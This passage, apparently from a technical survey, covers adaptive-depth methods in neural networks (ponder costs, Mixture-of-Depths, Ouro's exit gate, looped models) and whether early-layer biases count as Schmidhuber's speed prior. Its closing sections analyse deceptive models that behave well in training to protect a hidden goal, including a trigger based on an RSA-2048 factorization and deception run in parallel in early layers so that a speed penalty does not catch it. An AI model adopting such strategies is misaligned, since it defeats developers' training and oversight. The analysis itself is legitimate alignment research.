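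The rise at $\beta=0.01$ is evidence against a general preference for fewer steps. At the same setting, PonderNet used fewer steps than its prior on parity, while the language model used more. When the penalty on steps is weak, the number of steps seems to depend on the task and the model.

A strong preference for early stopping can also damage the later steps. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) varied $\lambda_p$ from 0.2 to 0.7 and found that 0.3 worked best. At higher values, almost all the weight in the loss fell on the first step. The states at later steps got worse, and running more steps no longer raised accuracy.

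Some models end up using only one step. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters and added modules that let three middle layers repeat. With either ACT or PonderNet, the model stopped after one pass and answered 50.0% of a set of mathematics questions correctly. It answered 54.7% correctly when it always made two passes.

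The charge may not be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues' own halting method doesn't charge for passes, but it also stopped mostly after one pass unless they required at least two. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) describes a similar instability in a small language model with a simple learned gate, where either almost no tokens stopped early or all of them stopped at the first step.

A model can predict few steps and still run many, even without the loophole that Graves described. Wu and colleagues combined PonderNet's prior with ACT's weighted average of states. Their models predicted fewer than four steps on average but ran 7.6 to 7.9 under a rule that stops a token once its halting probabilities add up to 90%. Under this rule, a token with more than 10% of its probability on the last step must run all eight steps, even if its predicted average is low.

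### How a charge separates networks A and B

A ponder cost would give network B a higher loss than network A, even though the two make identical predictions. Suppose both could stop after any layer and had learned to stop as soon as their answer was complete. Network A would take 10 steps and network B 30. With $\tau=0.01$ and equal remainders, network B's loss would be 0.2 higher. With $\tau=0.001$ it would be 0.02 higher, and in ordinary training, where $\tau$ is zero, the losses would be equal.

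The penalty depends on the position of the last useful layer, not on the number of useful layers, so Network B is also penalized for the 20 idle layers below its working ones. This is why a penalty on steps favours early layers. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applied ACT to image classifiers whose layers have different weights. Once a group of layers reaches the halting total, the network can skip the rest of that group, so it saves computation only if the useful layers come first.

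The designer also sets the strength of this preference, through the weight $\tau$. At $\tau=0.01$, an extra step is worth taking only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.01, which corresponds to a relative increase of about 1% in the probability of the correct answer. Graves suggests that the weight could be set in a more principled way if the costs of computation and error were known in the same units, such as money. Ordinary training has no single number that controls how strongly it favors early answers, if it favors them at all.

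A penalty on steps can also move answers earlier without saving computation. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) penalizes the expected step but always runs every step and combines their predictions. Training with this penalty makes the combined prediction rely less on later steps.

When the penalty per step was low, the number of steps varied widely among Graves's parity networks, and Graves concluded that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times. If gradient descent strongly preferred fast solutions, the counts should have been consistently low even with almost no penalty. The evidence is indirect, because these were small recurrent networks and the lowest penalty Graves tested was 0.0001 rather than zero.

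## Fixed budgets and learned exits in mixture-of-depths and looped models

A ponder cost increases the loss with every step. A designer can instead fix the total computation in advance and let training determine which tokens receive it. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mixture-of-Depths*, where certain layers of an ordinary transformer process only some of a text's tokens.

### Admitting 256 tokens out of 2,048

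Each restricted layer has a router, a learned vector $w_l$ that gives every token a score. For token $i$ the score is $r_{l,i}=w_l\cdot h_{l-1,i}$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the layer's attention and feedforward steps, while the others bypass both along the residual connection:

$$h_{l,i}=\begin{cases}h_{l-1,i}+r_{l,i}\,f_l(\tilde H_{l-1})_i & \text{if } r_{l,i} \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest}\\ h_{l-1,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

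Here $\tilde H_{l-1}$ contains only the vectors of the admitted tokens, so no token can attend to one that skipped the layer.

Picking the $k$ highest-scoring tokens gives the router no gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection the same. Raposo and colleagues therefore multiply the layer's update to each selected token by that token's score. If a larger update would lower the loss, gradient descent raises the score.

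The best results came from restricting every other layer to 256 of 2,048 tokens, a capacity of 12.5%. In a restricted layer, the feedforward step handles an eighth of the usual tokens. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the number of comparisons falls to one sixty-fourth, from 2,048² to 256². In a 24-layer model, a token would go through all 12 unrestricted layers and an average of 1.5 restricted ones, for a total of 13.5. This would save about 44% of the feedforward computation and 49% of the attention comparisons.

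This selection doesn't work when a model generates one token at a time. Whether token 100 ranks among the top 256 depends on the scores of the 1,948 tokens after it, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds a loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed cutoff and all other scores below it. This affected the main loss by 0.2% to 0.3%. The second uses a small separate network to predict from a token's vector whether the token will be selected, which doesn't affect the main loss. The predictions were right at least 97% of the time, and generating text this way hardly reduced performance.

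### A cap is not a price

During training, a restricted layer processes exactly 256 tokens of every text, however easy or hard the text is. The loss has no term for computation, so using less doesn't in itself lower the loss. The only drawback of processing one token is that the layer must skip another.

Suppose a layer could lower the loss on four tokens by the amounts below. With a cap of two tokens, the layer processes the two with the largest reductions, while with a penalty of 0.05 per token, it processes every token whose loss would fall by more than 0.05.

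| Text | Gain for each token | Admitted under a cap of two | Admitted at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| Easy | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | 0 |

The gains in the hard text are ten times as large, but the cap ignores this because it depends only on their order.

A cap also doesn't favour early layers. Early exit, as in LayerSkip, saves computation only by dropping the top layers. A token in a mixture-of-depths model can skip middle layers and enter later ones, and processing it in layer 4 takes as much computation as processing it in layer 20.

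Raposo and colleagues compared mixture-of-depths models with ordinary transformers that used the same total training compute. At the smallest of three compute budgets, the best ordinary transformer had 220 million parameters. A mixture-of-depths model of the same size reached a slightly lower loss and completed each training step over 60% faster. It took about as long to train because it ran for more steps. A model with random routing did much worse than an ordinary transformer, so the choice of tokens matters.

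The best mixture-of-depths models improved the loss by up to 1.5%. They were larger than the best ordinary models but used the same amount of computation for each pass through the network. Skipping some layers for some tokens freed computation, and using it to add layers helped more than using it to make the layers wider.

The router seems to respond to difficulty. Some tokens entered nearly every restricted layer and others hardly any, and in a preliminary analysis the model's predictions tended to be less certain at the tokens that entered more often. But when a token skips a layer, later tokens cannot attend to it there, so the router may admit an easy token because it helps the model predict the rest of the text.

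### Quotas for three depths

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) applies routing to a looped model. A router assigns each token a number of passes through the repeated layers, and a balancing rule stops too many tokens from getting the same depth.

One set of results shows how such a rule can raise the loss. The entropy of the depths is 1.099 when tokens are spread evenly over three depths. With a strong balancing penalty, the entropy was 1.076 and the loss was 3.024, hardly better than the 3.027 from random routing. A penalty one tenth as strong let the entropy fall to 0.921 and the loss to 2.912. The lowest loss, 2.908, came from a different balancing method that left the entropy at only 0.297, roughly the value when 93% of tokens share one depth. In these runs, good predictions didn't require much variation in depth. The figures don't show whether the most-used depth was the shallowest or the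 deepest. Every learned router was also under some pressure to balance, so the results can't show which depth routers would learn to use most without it.

### Ouro's exit gate

A looped model can also learn when to stop, without a quota. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. The smaller model has 24 layers, so four loops amount to 96 layers of computation. Training began with eight loops, but the loss became unstable and the researchers cut the number to four.

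After each loop, an exit gate estimates the probability of stopping there, using the same formula as PonderNet. At inference, the model stops processing a token at the first loop where the running total of these probabilities reaches a chosen threshold. If the probabilities for four loops are 0.05, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 stops the token at loop 2 and a threshold of 0.5 stops it at loop 3.

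For each token, pretraining minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p_t\,\mathcal L_t-\beta H(p),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of exiting at loop $t$, $\mathcal L_t$ is the prediction loss there, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the exit probabilities. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

Zhu and colleagues added the entropy term because they expect the gate would always select the last loop without it. Extra loops usually lower the prediction loss, so gradient descent moves probability toward the later ones. Those loops then get more weight in training, so they improve further and gain still more probability.

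The entropy term differs from a penalty on each loop. Suppose a token's loss is 3.00 after one loop, 2.60 after two, 2.50 after three and 2.48 after four. If these losses stay fixed and the gate can produce any exit distribution, the best exit probabilities with the entropy term are proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L_t/\beta}$. The table compares them with the best exit probabilities under the prediction loss alone and under a per-loop penalty.

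| Added to the prediction loss | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Average loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Entropy term, $\beta=0.05$ | 0% | 5% | 38% | 57% | 3.5 |
| Charge of 0.05 per loop | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 |

If all four loops gave the same prediction loss, that loss would not affect where the model exits. The entropy term would spread the exits evenly across the loops, while the penalty on extra loops would put them all at loop 1.

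### Why Ouro uses an even prior

The entropy term is equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty for departing from a uniform prior over the four loops. PonderNet's geometric prior, by contrast, favours early stopping. Zhu and colleagues wanted exits to depend on the input's difficulty, not on a general preference for less computation, and wanted the later loops to receive enough training.

Zhu and colleagues compared the priors on a model with 776 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. Geometric priors gave a higher training loss than the even prior, and the gap grew as the prior favoured early exits more strongly. Part of the gap may come from how the loss is measured. If the plotted loss weights each loop by its exit probability, a prior that favours loop 1 gives more weight to the model's worst predictions, even if its fourth loop is as good as it would be under the even prior.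 But they also report that the even prior gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

A uniform prior doesn't penalize extra loops, but training still rewards early answers because the loss scores the intermediate predictions, as in CALM's training. This pressure can make the later loops useless. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) trained Ouro-style models with 160 million parameters. When they kept $\beta$ at 0.1 from the start, the later loops barely changed the first loop's result. They avoided this by raising $\beta$ slowly. The original Ouro models also started at 0.1 but still learned to use several loops, so the outcome must depend on other settings too.

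### A small price in the final tuning

After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gate, with a rule that works much like a price. For each token they measured $I$, the amount by which another loop lowered the loss, and set the target probability of continuing to

$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(I-0.005)\big).$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, so the gate should almost certainly continue. The target is one half when the improvement is 0.005. Since the improvement $I$ can't be negative, the target never falls below 0.44, so the gate learns to stop with a probability of only 56% even when an extra loop achieves nothing. The threshold for continuing is therefore low, and the gate is only weakly trained to stop below it.

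### How much each loop adds

Most of the accuracy on standard tests comes from the first two loops. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller base model on MMLU and of its reasoning-trained version on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The final training setting used at most four loops, so the results at eight loops are extrapolations.

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
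| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 66.8% |

After one loop, the model correctly answers a fair share of the MMLU questions but almost none of the olympiad problems. Accuracy levels off after about the same number of loops on both tests.

Individual answers can change later than these averages suggest. Zhu and colleagues gave the smaller model 1,000 pairs of questions, many of them ambiguous, and asked whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The model's answers after loops 2 and 4 matched for only 361 pairs, fewer than the 500 expected if each answer were a coin flip. The answers hardly changed after loop 4.

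### Whether the gate recognizes hard inputs

On MMLU, the pretrained gate reached about 64% accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops, and the gate with the extra tuning reached 66%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that both beat a fixed number of loops. But giving a random half of the questions two loops and the other half three would also average 2.5 loops, with an expected accuracy of 63.6% based on the table. Compared with that baseline, the pretrained gate adds almost nothing and the tuned gate adds about two points.

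*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made such a comparison directly by assigning whole questions to different depths. On 50 held-out questions, Ouro's gate gave no robust gain over a random assignment with the same mix of depths. The sample is small, and the test averages the gate's output over each prompt, so it could miss gains from choosing a depth for each token.

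Mishra and colleagues looked at where individual tokens stopped in the released Ouro models. Almost no token stopped at loop 1. Most stopped at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same loop as the previous token. At a threshold of 0.3, about 80% of the tokens that the reasoning models generated stopped at loop 2.

The researchers blame the entropy term, which applies to every token separately and so gives easy and hard tokens similar exit probabilities. They instead apply the prior to the exit probabilities averaged over a training batch. Suppose four tokens are each certain to exit at a different one of four loops. Their average is even across the loops, so the new penalty is zero, while the original penalty is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for every token. In the small models trained this way, neighbouring tokens more often stopped two or more loops apart. In the samples the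 researchers inspected, the tokens that stopped early were commas, spaces and other easy ones. The average exit was still around loop 3, about the same as with the original penalty.

Exiting early also saves no computation in Ouro's own code, which runs all four loops for every token because later tokens may need to attend to a token's state at any loop. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens read the deepest state available instead, much as CALM copies states upward. With this change, the smaller Ouro model averaged 59.5% on four tests that require written answers, using 2.39 loops per generated token, compared with 35.8% when every token got two loops and 60.5% when every token got three. Some of the advantage over two loops came from still running the prompt through all four. When exits applied to the prompt as well, the model averaged 58.0% with 2.63 loops. Giving a few tokens extra loops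 can evidently make a large difference to a written answer.

### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model without a gate, a quota or a penalty for extra computation. Its 3.5 billion parameters are in two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers, so 32 repetitions amount to 132 layers of computation. Training used a random number of repetitions, averaging about 32, and the loss included only the prediction after the last one.

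The trained model can still stop early. Geiping and colleagues stopped the repetitions for a token once the KL divergence between two successive predictions fell below 0.0005. This lowered the model's score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56. Some tokens needed far fewer repetitions than others, although every token in a text had received the same number during training. The model's states kept changing longest at the key parts of a question and at the start of the reply.

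The number of repetitions didn't simply increase with difficulty. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more repetitions on average than high-school mathematics questions. Much of a mathematical answer may consist of routine tokens, and the model's predictions may take longer to settle on a moral question even if it isn't harder to compute.

Accuracy shows more clearly which tasks benefit from extra repetitions. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the model scored 91.5% with eight repetitions and 93.5% with 32. On the harder ARC science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model could apparently use the extra repetitions to draw on more of the prompt.

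Training with random step counts encourages a model to settle on an answer early. If a run may end after 15 repetitions or after 50, the model does best when it has a good prediction by the fifteenth and keeps it through later repetitions. Layer dropout similarly rewards a network for working when its later layers are missing.

Even so, longer training did not move the answers into the first repetition.

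| Training tokens | ARC, 1 repetition | ARC, 32 repetitions | SciQ, 1 repetition | SciQ, 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 billion | 23.7% | 29.2% | 54.1% | 80.6% |
| 800 billion | 24.1% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 93.5% |

Almost all of the improvement on these tests came from the repeated computation, although perplexity improved somewhat even with a single repetition. This is only weak evidence against a preference for early answers, because training almost never sampled a repetition count of one and so hardly rewarded good predictions after a single repetition.

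### When extra steps are free

One of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs ended up using only one repetition. Its perplexity was the same after one repetition as after 32, because the model had learned to ignore the state from the previous repetition. Training can therefore reach a one-repetition solution even when nothing penalizes computation. Geiping and colleagues treat this run as a failure to learn. Its loss was higher than that of the successful run, which used a different normalization and a lower learning rate, so it doesn't show that training prefers fewer repetitions when the predictions are equally good.

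The available measurement suggests that a model that can choose its own depth does not stop early when the penalty for extra depth is very small. At the lowest penalty that Wu and colleagues tested, their looped language model used nearly every step it was allowed. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' expectation that a gate without an entropy term would always run to the last loop.

Using every step doesn't imply that training favors computation for its own sake either. Extra steps usually lowered the loss a little, which is enough for training to favor them when nothing penalizes them. A preference for computation itself would show only on tokens whose loss is the same after two loops as after four, where the prediction loss doesn't push the gate either way. Even there, the gate could run to the last loop because it uses the same weights for every token and learns to continue from the tokens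 that do benefit. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a gate without an entropy term on text where no token benefits from more than two loops, and recording whether it stops after the second.

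## Whether a bias toward early layers is a speed prior

The name "speed prior" comes from the theory of sequence prediction. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the Speed Prior in a 2000 technical report and devoted a paper to it in 2002. He proposed it as an alternative to the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to data that short programs can produce, however long those programs run. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) bases the Speed Prior on the postulate that all the data no method can compute within time $t$ should together have a prior probability at most inversely proportional to $t$.

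### Running time as one over t

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed Schmidhuber's prior and a close variant of their own. For data $x$, the variant is

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that print $x$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$. Without the division by $t$, the sum would be the Solomonoff prior. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has the same weight as a 21-bit program that takes 500.

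The postulate follows from the formula. If no program can print some data within $t$ steps, every term for those data is less than $2^{-|p|}/t$. Because no program is the beginning of another, the $2^{-|p|}$ sum to at most 1, so all such data together have a weight of at most $1/t$.

Schmidhuber defined the original prior through coin tosses. Whenever a program runs out of time, a toss either doubles its time budget or ends the run, so a program is half as likely to run for twice as long. When the program needs another bit, a toss supplies it and the time budget halves. Each bit of length therefore divides the program's probability by four. Filan and colleagues showed that the resulting weight is $2^{-2|p|}/t$, up to a constant factor. In both versions, a program's weight is inversely proportional to its running time $t$.

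A predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ can still predict well despite this preference for speed. It makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a sequence that some program can generate in polynomial time.

### What an extra step costs

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of one term turns its weight into a penalty in bits, $|p|+\log_2 t$. Doubling the running time adds one bit, as much as making the program one bit longer. PonderNet's geometric prior instead adds a fixed penalty for each step. With a stopping rate of 0.2, each extra step multiplies the weight by 0.8, which adds 0.32 bits.

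| Change in the number of steps | Cost under $1/t$ | Cost under the geometric prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 10 to 20 | 1 bit | 3.2 bits |
| 10 to 30 | 1.6 bits | 6.4 bits |
| 100 to 200 | 1 bit | 32 bits |

The gap is wider still for a long text, because $t$ counts the steps for the whole output. Suppose a model takes 20 steps per token instead of 10 on a text of a million tokens. This doubles its total running time, which adds a penalty of one bit for the entire text. A ponder cost of 0.01 per step would add 0.1 nats to the loss at every token, for a total of 100,000 nats, or about 144,000 bits.

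Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, doubling the computation is worthwhile if it improves the prediction of the whole text by more than one bit in total. Such a prior would hardly stop a language model from using all its layers. It would matter mainly when choosing between solutions with almost exactly the same loss.

### Why alignment researchers care about speed

Alignment researchers took up the idea because they worried about deceptive models. Such a model has a goal its developers didn't intend, knows it is in training, and behaves well so that gradient descent won't change the goal. It may have to work out that behaving well serves its goal, and keep checking whether it still needs to, while an honest model can go straight to the task. If this extra reasoning takes extra steps, training that favours fewer steps might select against deception.

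*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post from 2022, makes the argument with three deliberately simplified programs.

| Program | Goal it stores | Extra work on each task | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the training objective | None | Medium | Shortest |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Works out why it should do well in training, and what the training objective is | Shortest | Longest |
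| Fast deceptive | Both of these goals | Checks whether it is still in training | Slightly longer than honest | Slightly longer than honest |

The fast deceptive program might use a factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, as its signal to misbehave. Developers who can't factor the number can't fake this signal during training, so they would never see the program misbehave. But it is slightly longer and slower than the honest program, so a prior on speed and simplicity ranks it lower.

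The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so which one ranks higher depends on how heavily speed is weighted against length. The post suggests that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again, because a search has to go through other candidates first, but calls this intuition vague.

The intuition fails under the $1/t$ penalty. Suppose the honest program needs 100 extra bits to store the training objective, and the deceptive program takes ten times as long because it works the objective out. The deceptive program is 100 bits shorter, and its extra running time adds a penalty of only 3.3 bits. The total penalties would be equal only if it took $2^{100}$ times as long as the honest program, which is roughly what a blind search through every 100-bit description would take. If the program can search much more efficiently than that, working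 out the objective is penalized less than storing it.

A fixed penalty per step can reverse the result, because storage counts once but the search counts on every task. At 0.01 nats per step, ten extra steps on each of a million tasks add up to 100,000 nats, far more than 100 bits.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith compared the extra computation a deceptive model needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. He imagined a model with a trillion parameters and 1,000 layers that carries out fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, it uses around 0.1% of the model's computation. Representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, would take at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore thinks a deceptive model probably loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from the simpler goal. He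 calls the calculation hazy and says noise in training could outweigh both differences.

His comparison treats a given share of the computation as about equal to the same share of the parameters. The $1/t$ penalty gives the opposite answer. Increasing the running time by 0.1% adds 0.0014 bits, while a million parameters add a million bits even at one bit each. So a speed prior might select for or against deception, depending on how it weighs time against length.

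### Varying the amount of computation

Neural networks run for a fixed number of layers, and the anonymous post's author admitted knowing no way to vary the size of the running network smoothly. A network could repeat its computation a learned number of times, but according to the post, an ordinary gradient couldn't update that number. PonderNet had provided a gradient that could the year before, by learning the probability of stopping at each step.

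The post proposes starting training with few repetitions and allowing more only if the model can't do the task well. To succeed, a deceptive program has to both solve the task and reason about training, so an honest program should need no more repetitions than a deceptive one.

Limiting the number of repetitions caps computation without penalizing what the model uses below the cap. If the honest program needs the equivalent of 4.2 repetitions, training fails with four and succeeds with five, which leaves 0.8 of a repetition for other computation. Easy tasks leave even more, because the cap has to be high enough for the hard ones.

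A reader of one of the posts about speed priors suggested that gradient descent might already favour minimal depth. As evidence, the reader cited work on image classifiers that make little use of extra layers, on short paths in residual networks, and on the low-rank bias of deep networks. If the reader is right, researchers might strengthen a preference for speed by adjusting the mechanisms behind these effects.

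To count as a speed prior, a bias toward early layers should apply between solutions with equal loss, concern sequential computation, persist until the end of training, and trade off against description length.

### Does the preference hold at equal loss?

Image classifiers meet this condition best. Galanti and colleagues trained 16-layer networks that separated their training images by layer 8, although other weights could have fitted the images without separating them until later. Murali and colleagues used pictures with two cues, either of which was enough to classify them, and the networks usually learned the cue that needed fewer layers.

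The evidence from transformers is mixed. A model trained with layer dropout depended less on its last layers than an ordinary model with nearly the same loss. A strong speed prior should have led ordinary training to a similar solution without dropout. A weak speed prior could still exist if other influences outweighed it.

Ponder costs meet the condition by design, as do the early-exit losses in CALM and LayerSkip.

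### Does it concern sequential computation?

The term "speed prior" covers several measures of speed. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) includes circuit depth (the longest chain of operations from input to output) and combinations of running time with description length. Running time can be the maximum over all inputs or the average over a particular distribution of inputs.

Networks A and B, which have the same ten working layers at different heights, show how much the choice matters.

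| Measure | Network A | Network B | Weight of A relative to B under $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that run | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Circuit depth without the idle layers | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Layers until the answer is complete | 10 | 30 | 3 |

Only the last measure differs between the two networks, and it counts as a running time only if the network can stop once it has the answer. An ordinary transformer runs every layer regardless, so a bias toward early layers doesn't change its running time during training. The bias favours solutions that could run faster if someone later added an early exit.

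A bias toward short paths fits the condition better, because a short path has few sequential operations, but it doesn't favour network A over network B. So the implicit bias most clearly related to sequential computation isn't a bias toward early layers.

Among the explicit methods, ponder costs charge for steps in sequence, while mixture-of-depths reduces the total arithmetic without charging for long chains of layers.

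Widening a layer adds arithmetic but no sequential steps, so a larger network doesn't necessarily take more steps. An objection of Hubinger's, which the anonymous post repeats, may therefore confuse size with speed. It holds that choosing the fastest model that fits the training data might mean choosing one of the worst, because models just large enough to fit their data often generalize badly. If an experiment varies only width, its results are weak evidence about a preference for fewer steps.

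### Does it survive to the end of training?

Schmidhuber's preference for faster programs doesn't fade as data accumulate. Filan and colleagues proved for their variant that, as sequences get longer, programs whose running time grows faster than that of a known program eventually contribute almost nothing. But a program that is slower only by a constant factor keeps its share of the weight. If network A could stop after 10 layers per token and network B after 30, A would have three times B's weight after a thousand tokens and also after a billion.

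In VGG-19, the division between the working layers and the rest formed early in training and stayed in place, so at least some image classifiers meet this condition. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers came to resemble the last layer less as training went on. That result shows no sign of a preference for early layers that grows or even persists, but it doesn't rule out a speed prior, because such a prior allows extra steps whenever they improve the predictions enough.

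The head start of short paths may also concern learning speed rather than running speed. Gradient descent can learn one solution in fewer training steps than another even if both take equally long to run. In the two-path example, a large starting weight was enough for the long path to end up producing most of the answer. A bias toward whatever training learns first would look like a speed prior only where solutions that are learned quickly also run quickly.

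An explicit penalty applies as long as it stays in the loss, but it may not keep the number of steps low. In Wu and colleagues' looped language model, the expected number of steps rose during training under a weak version of PonderNet's penalty.

### Does it trade off against description length?

A speed prior should accept a longer description if it saves enough time, and the original formula specifies exactly how much time is enough. Consider a program that reports whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones. It could look up the answer in a table of all 1,024 answers in one step, or compute it with a short rule in ten steps. Counting one bit per entry and ignoring the length of the rule, the table adds about 1,024 bits of description, while its tenfold speedup offsets only 3.3 bits under the $1/t$ prior, so the prior favours the rule. A ponder cost of 0.01 per step, summed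 over a million inputs, adds a penalty of 90,000 nats for the rule's nine extra steps, which favours the table.

None of the implicit biases has been shown to trade simplicity for speed. In most of the experiments, the solutions that settle early are also simple. Baldock and colleagues' networks settled later on mislabelled images, which also take longer to describe because they are exceptions. A low-rank network is simpler in the sense that it uses fewer directions. Handwritten digits may be an easier cue than clothing as well as a shallower one. A preference for simple solutions could therefore produce these results even if running time had no influence.

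An experiment could separate depth from description length by using a task with two solutions, one shallow with a long description and one deep with a short description. If training produced the shallow solution when both had equal loss, and did so less often as that solution's description grew, that would be direct evidence that training trades description length against depth.

Ponder costs penalize computation steps but not description length. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which is at best a rough substitute for penalizing description length. A designer who uses both sets the tradeoff between them by choosing the strength of each penalty, but of the two, ordinary training uses only weight decay.

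### The case for a weak speed prior

The strongest case for calling this bias a speed prior comes from tasks that a network can solve with layers to spare. The 16-layer classifier, for example, separates its training images by layer 8. A user could read the answer there with the nearest-centre rule and discard the upper eight layers, halving the running time with almost no loss of training accuracy. The network was not explicitly trained to allow this. Making it deeper doesn't make its answers settle later, and one possible mechanism, the gradient through short paths, involves sequential steps.

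A $1/t$ prior favors a program that runs in half the time by only one bit, so even a slight preference for early layers would be strong enough to match Schmidhuber's formula. The preference would matter only where different solutions have about the same loss. That could explain why it seems to appear in small classifiers, which can fit all their training data, and not in language models, where extra layers keep improving the predictions.

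One objection to calling this bias a speed prior is that the layers after the answer settles still run. During training, a 16-layer network takes the same time whether its answer settles at layer 8 or layer 15, so training can't have favored layer 8 for saving time. VGG-19 also needs its upper layers to pass the answer on. "Weak speed prior" therefore fairly describes where some classifiers settle their answers, but it is misleading as an explanation of why they settle there.

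### Deceptive computation in the early layers

The second reply is that a bias toward early layers may not do what alignment researchers wanted a speed prior to do, which is to favor honest models over deceptive ones. Suppose an honest model completes its answer at layer 20 of 32. A deceptive model could use a few attention heads in layers 5 to 8 to decide to behave well, while the rest of those layers work on the task. If the two computations run in parallel, both models settle at layer 20, and the bias favors neither. Carlsmith likewise warns that an estimate based on sequential steps may not apply to reasoning that runs in parallel.

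Even if the extra reasoning delayed the answer to layer 23, the $1/t$ penalty would be only 0.2 bits. A deceptive model could also avoid most of the delay by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith notes that the stored conclusion would also take up space, and that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal behind it.

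If the answer settles at layer 12 of 32, the model can also use the other 20 layers for computation that affects later tokens through attention. A penalty on the settling layer wouldn't apply to that computation. A model that writes out its reasoning can do even more computation, because each new token gives it another pass through the whole network, and a bias toward early layers doesn't limit the number of passes.

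A penalty on the total number of sequential steps would apply to the extra passes but not to the parallel work. Hubinger has argued that even the smallest circuit for a task might be deceptive, because the most efficient way to handle many tasks may be to search for a program that solves each one. That search may find simple programs before fast ones, even if the search itself is fast. The anonymous post expresses doubt about Hubinger's proof, but the argument shows why a preference for speed in the whole network needn't extend to the programs it finds.
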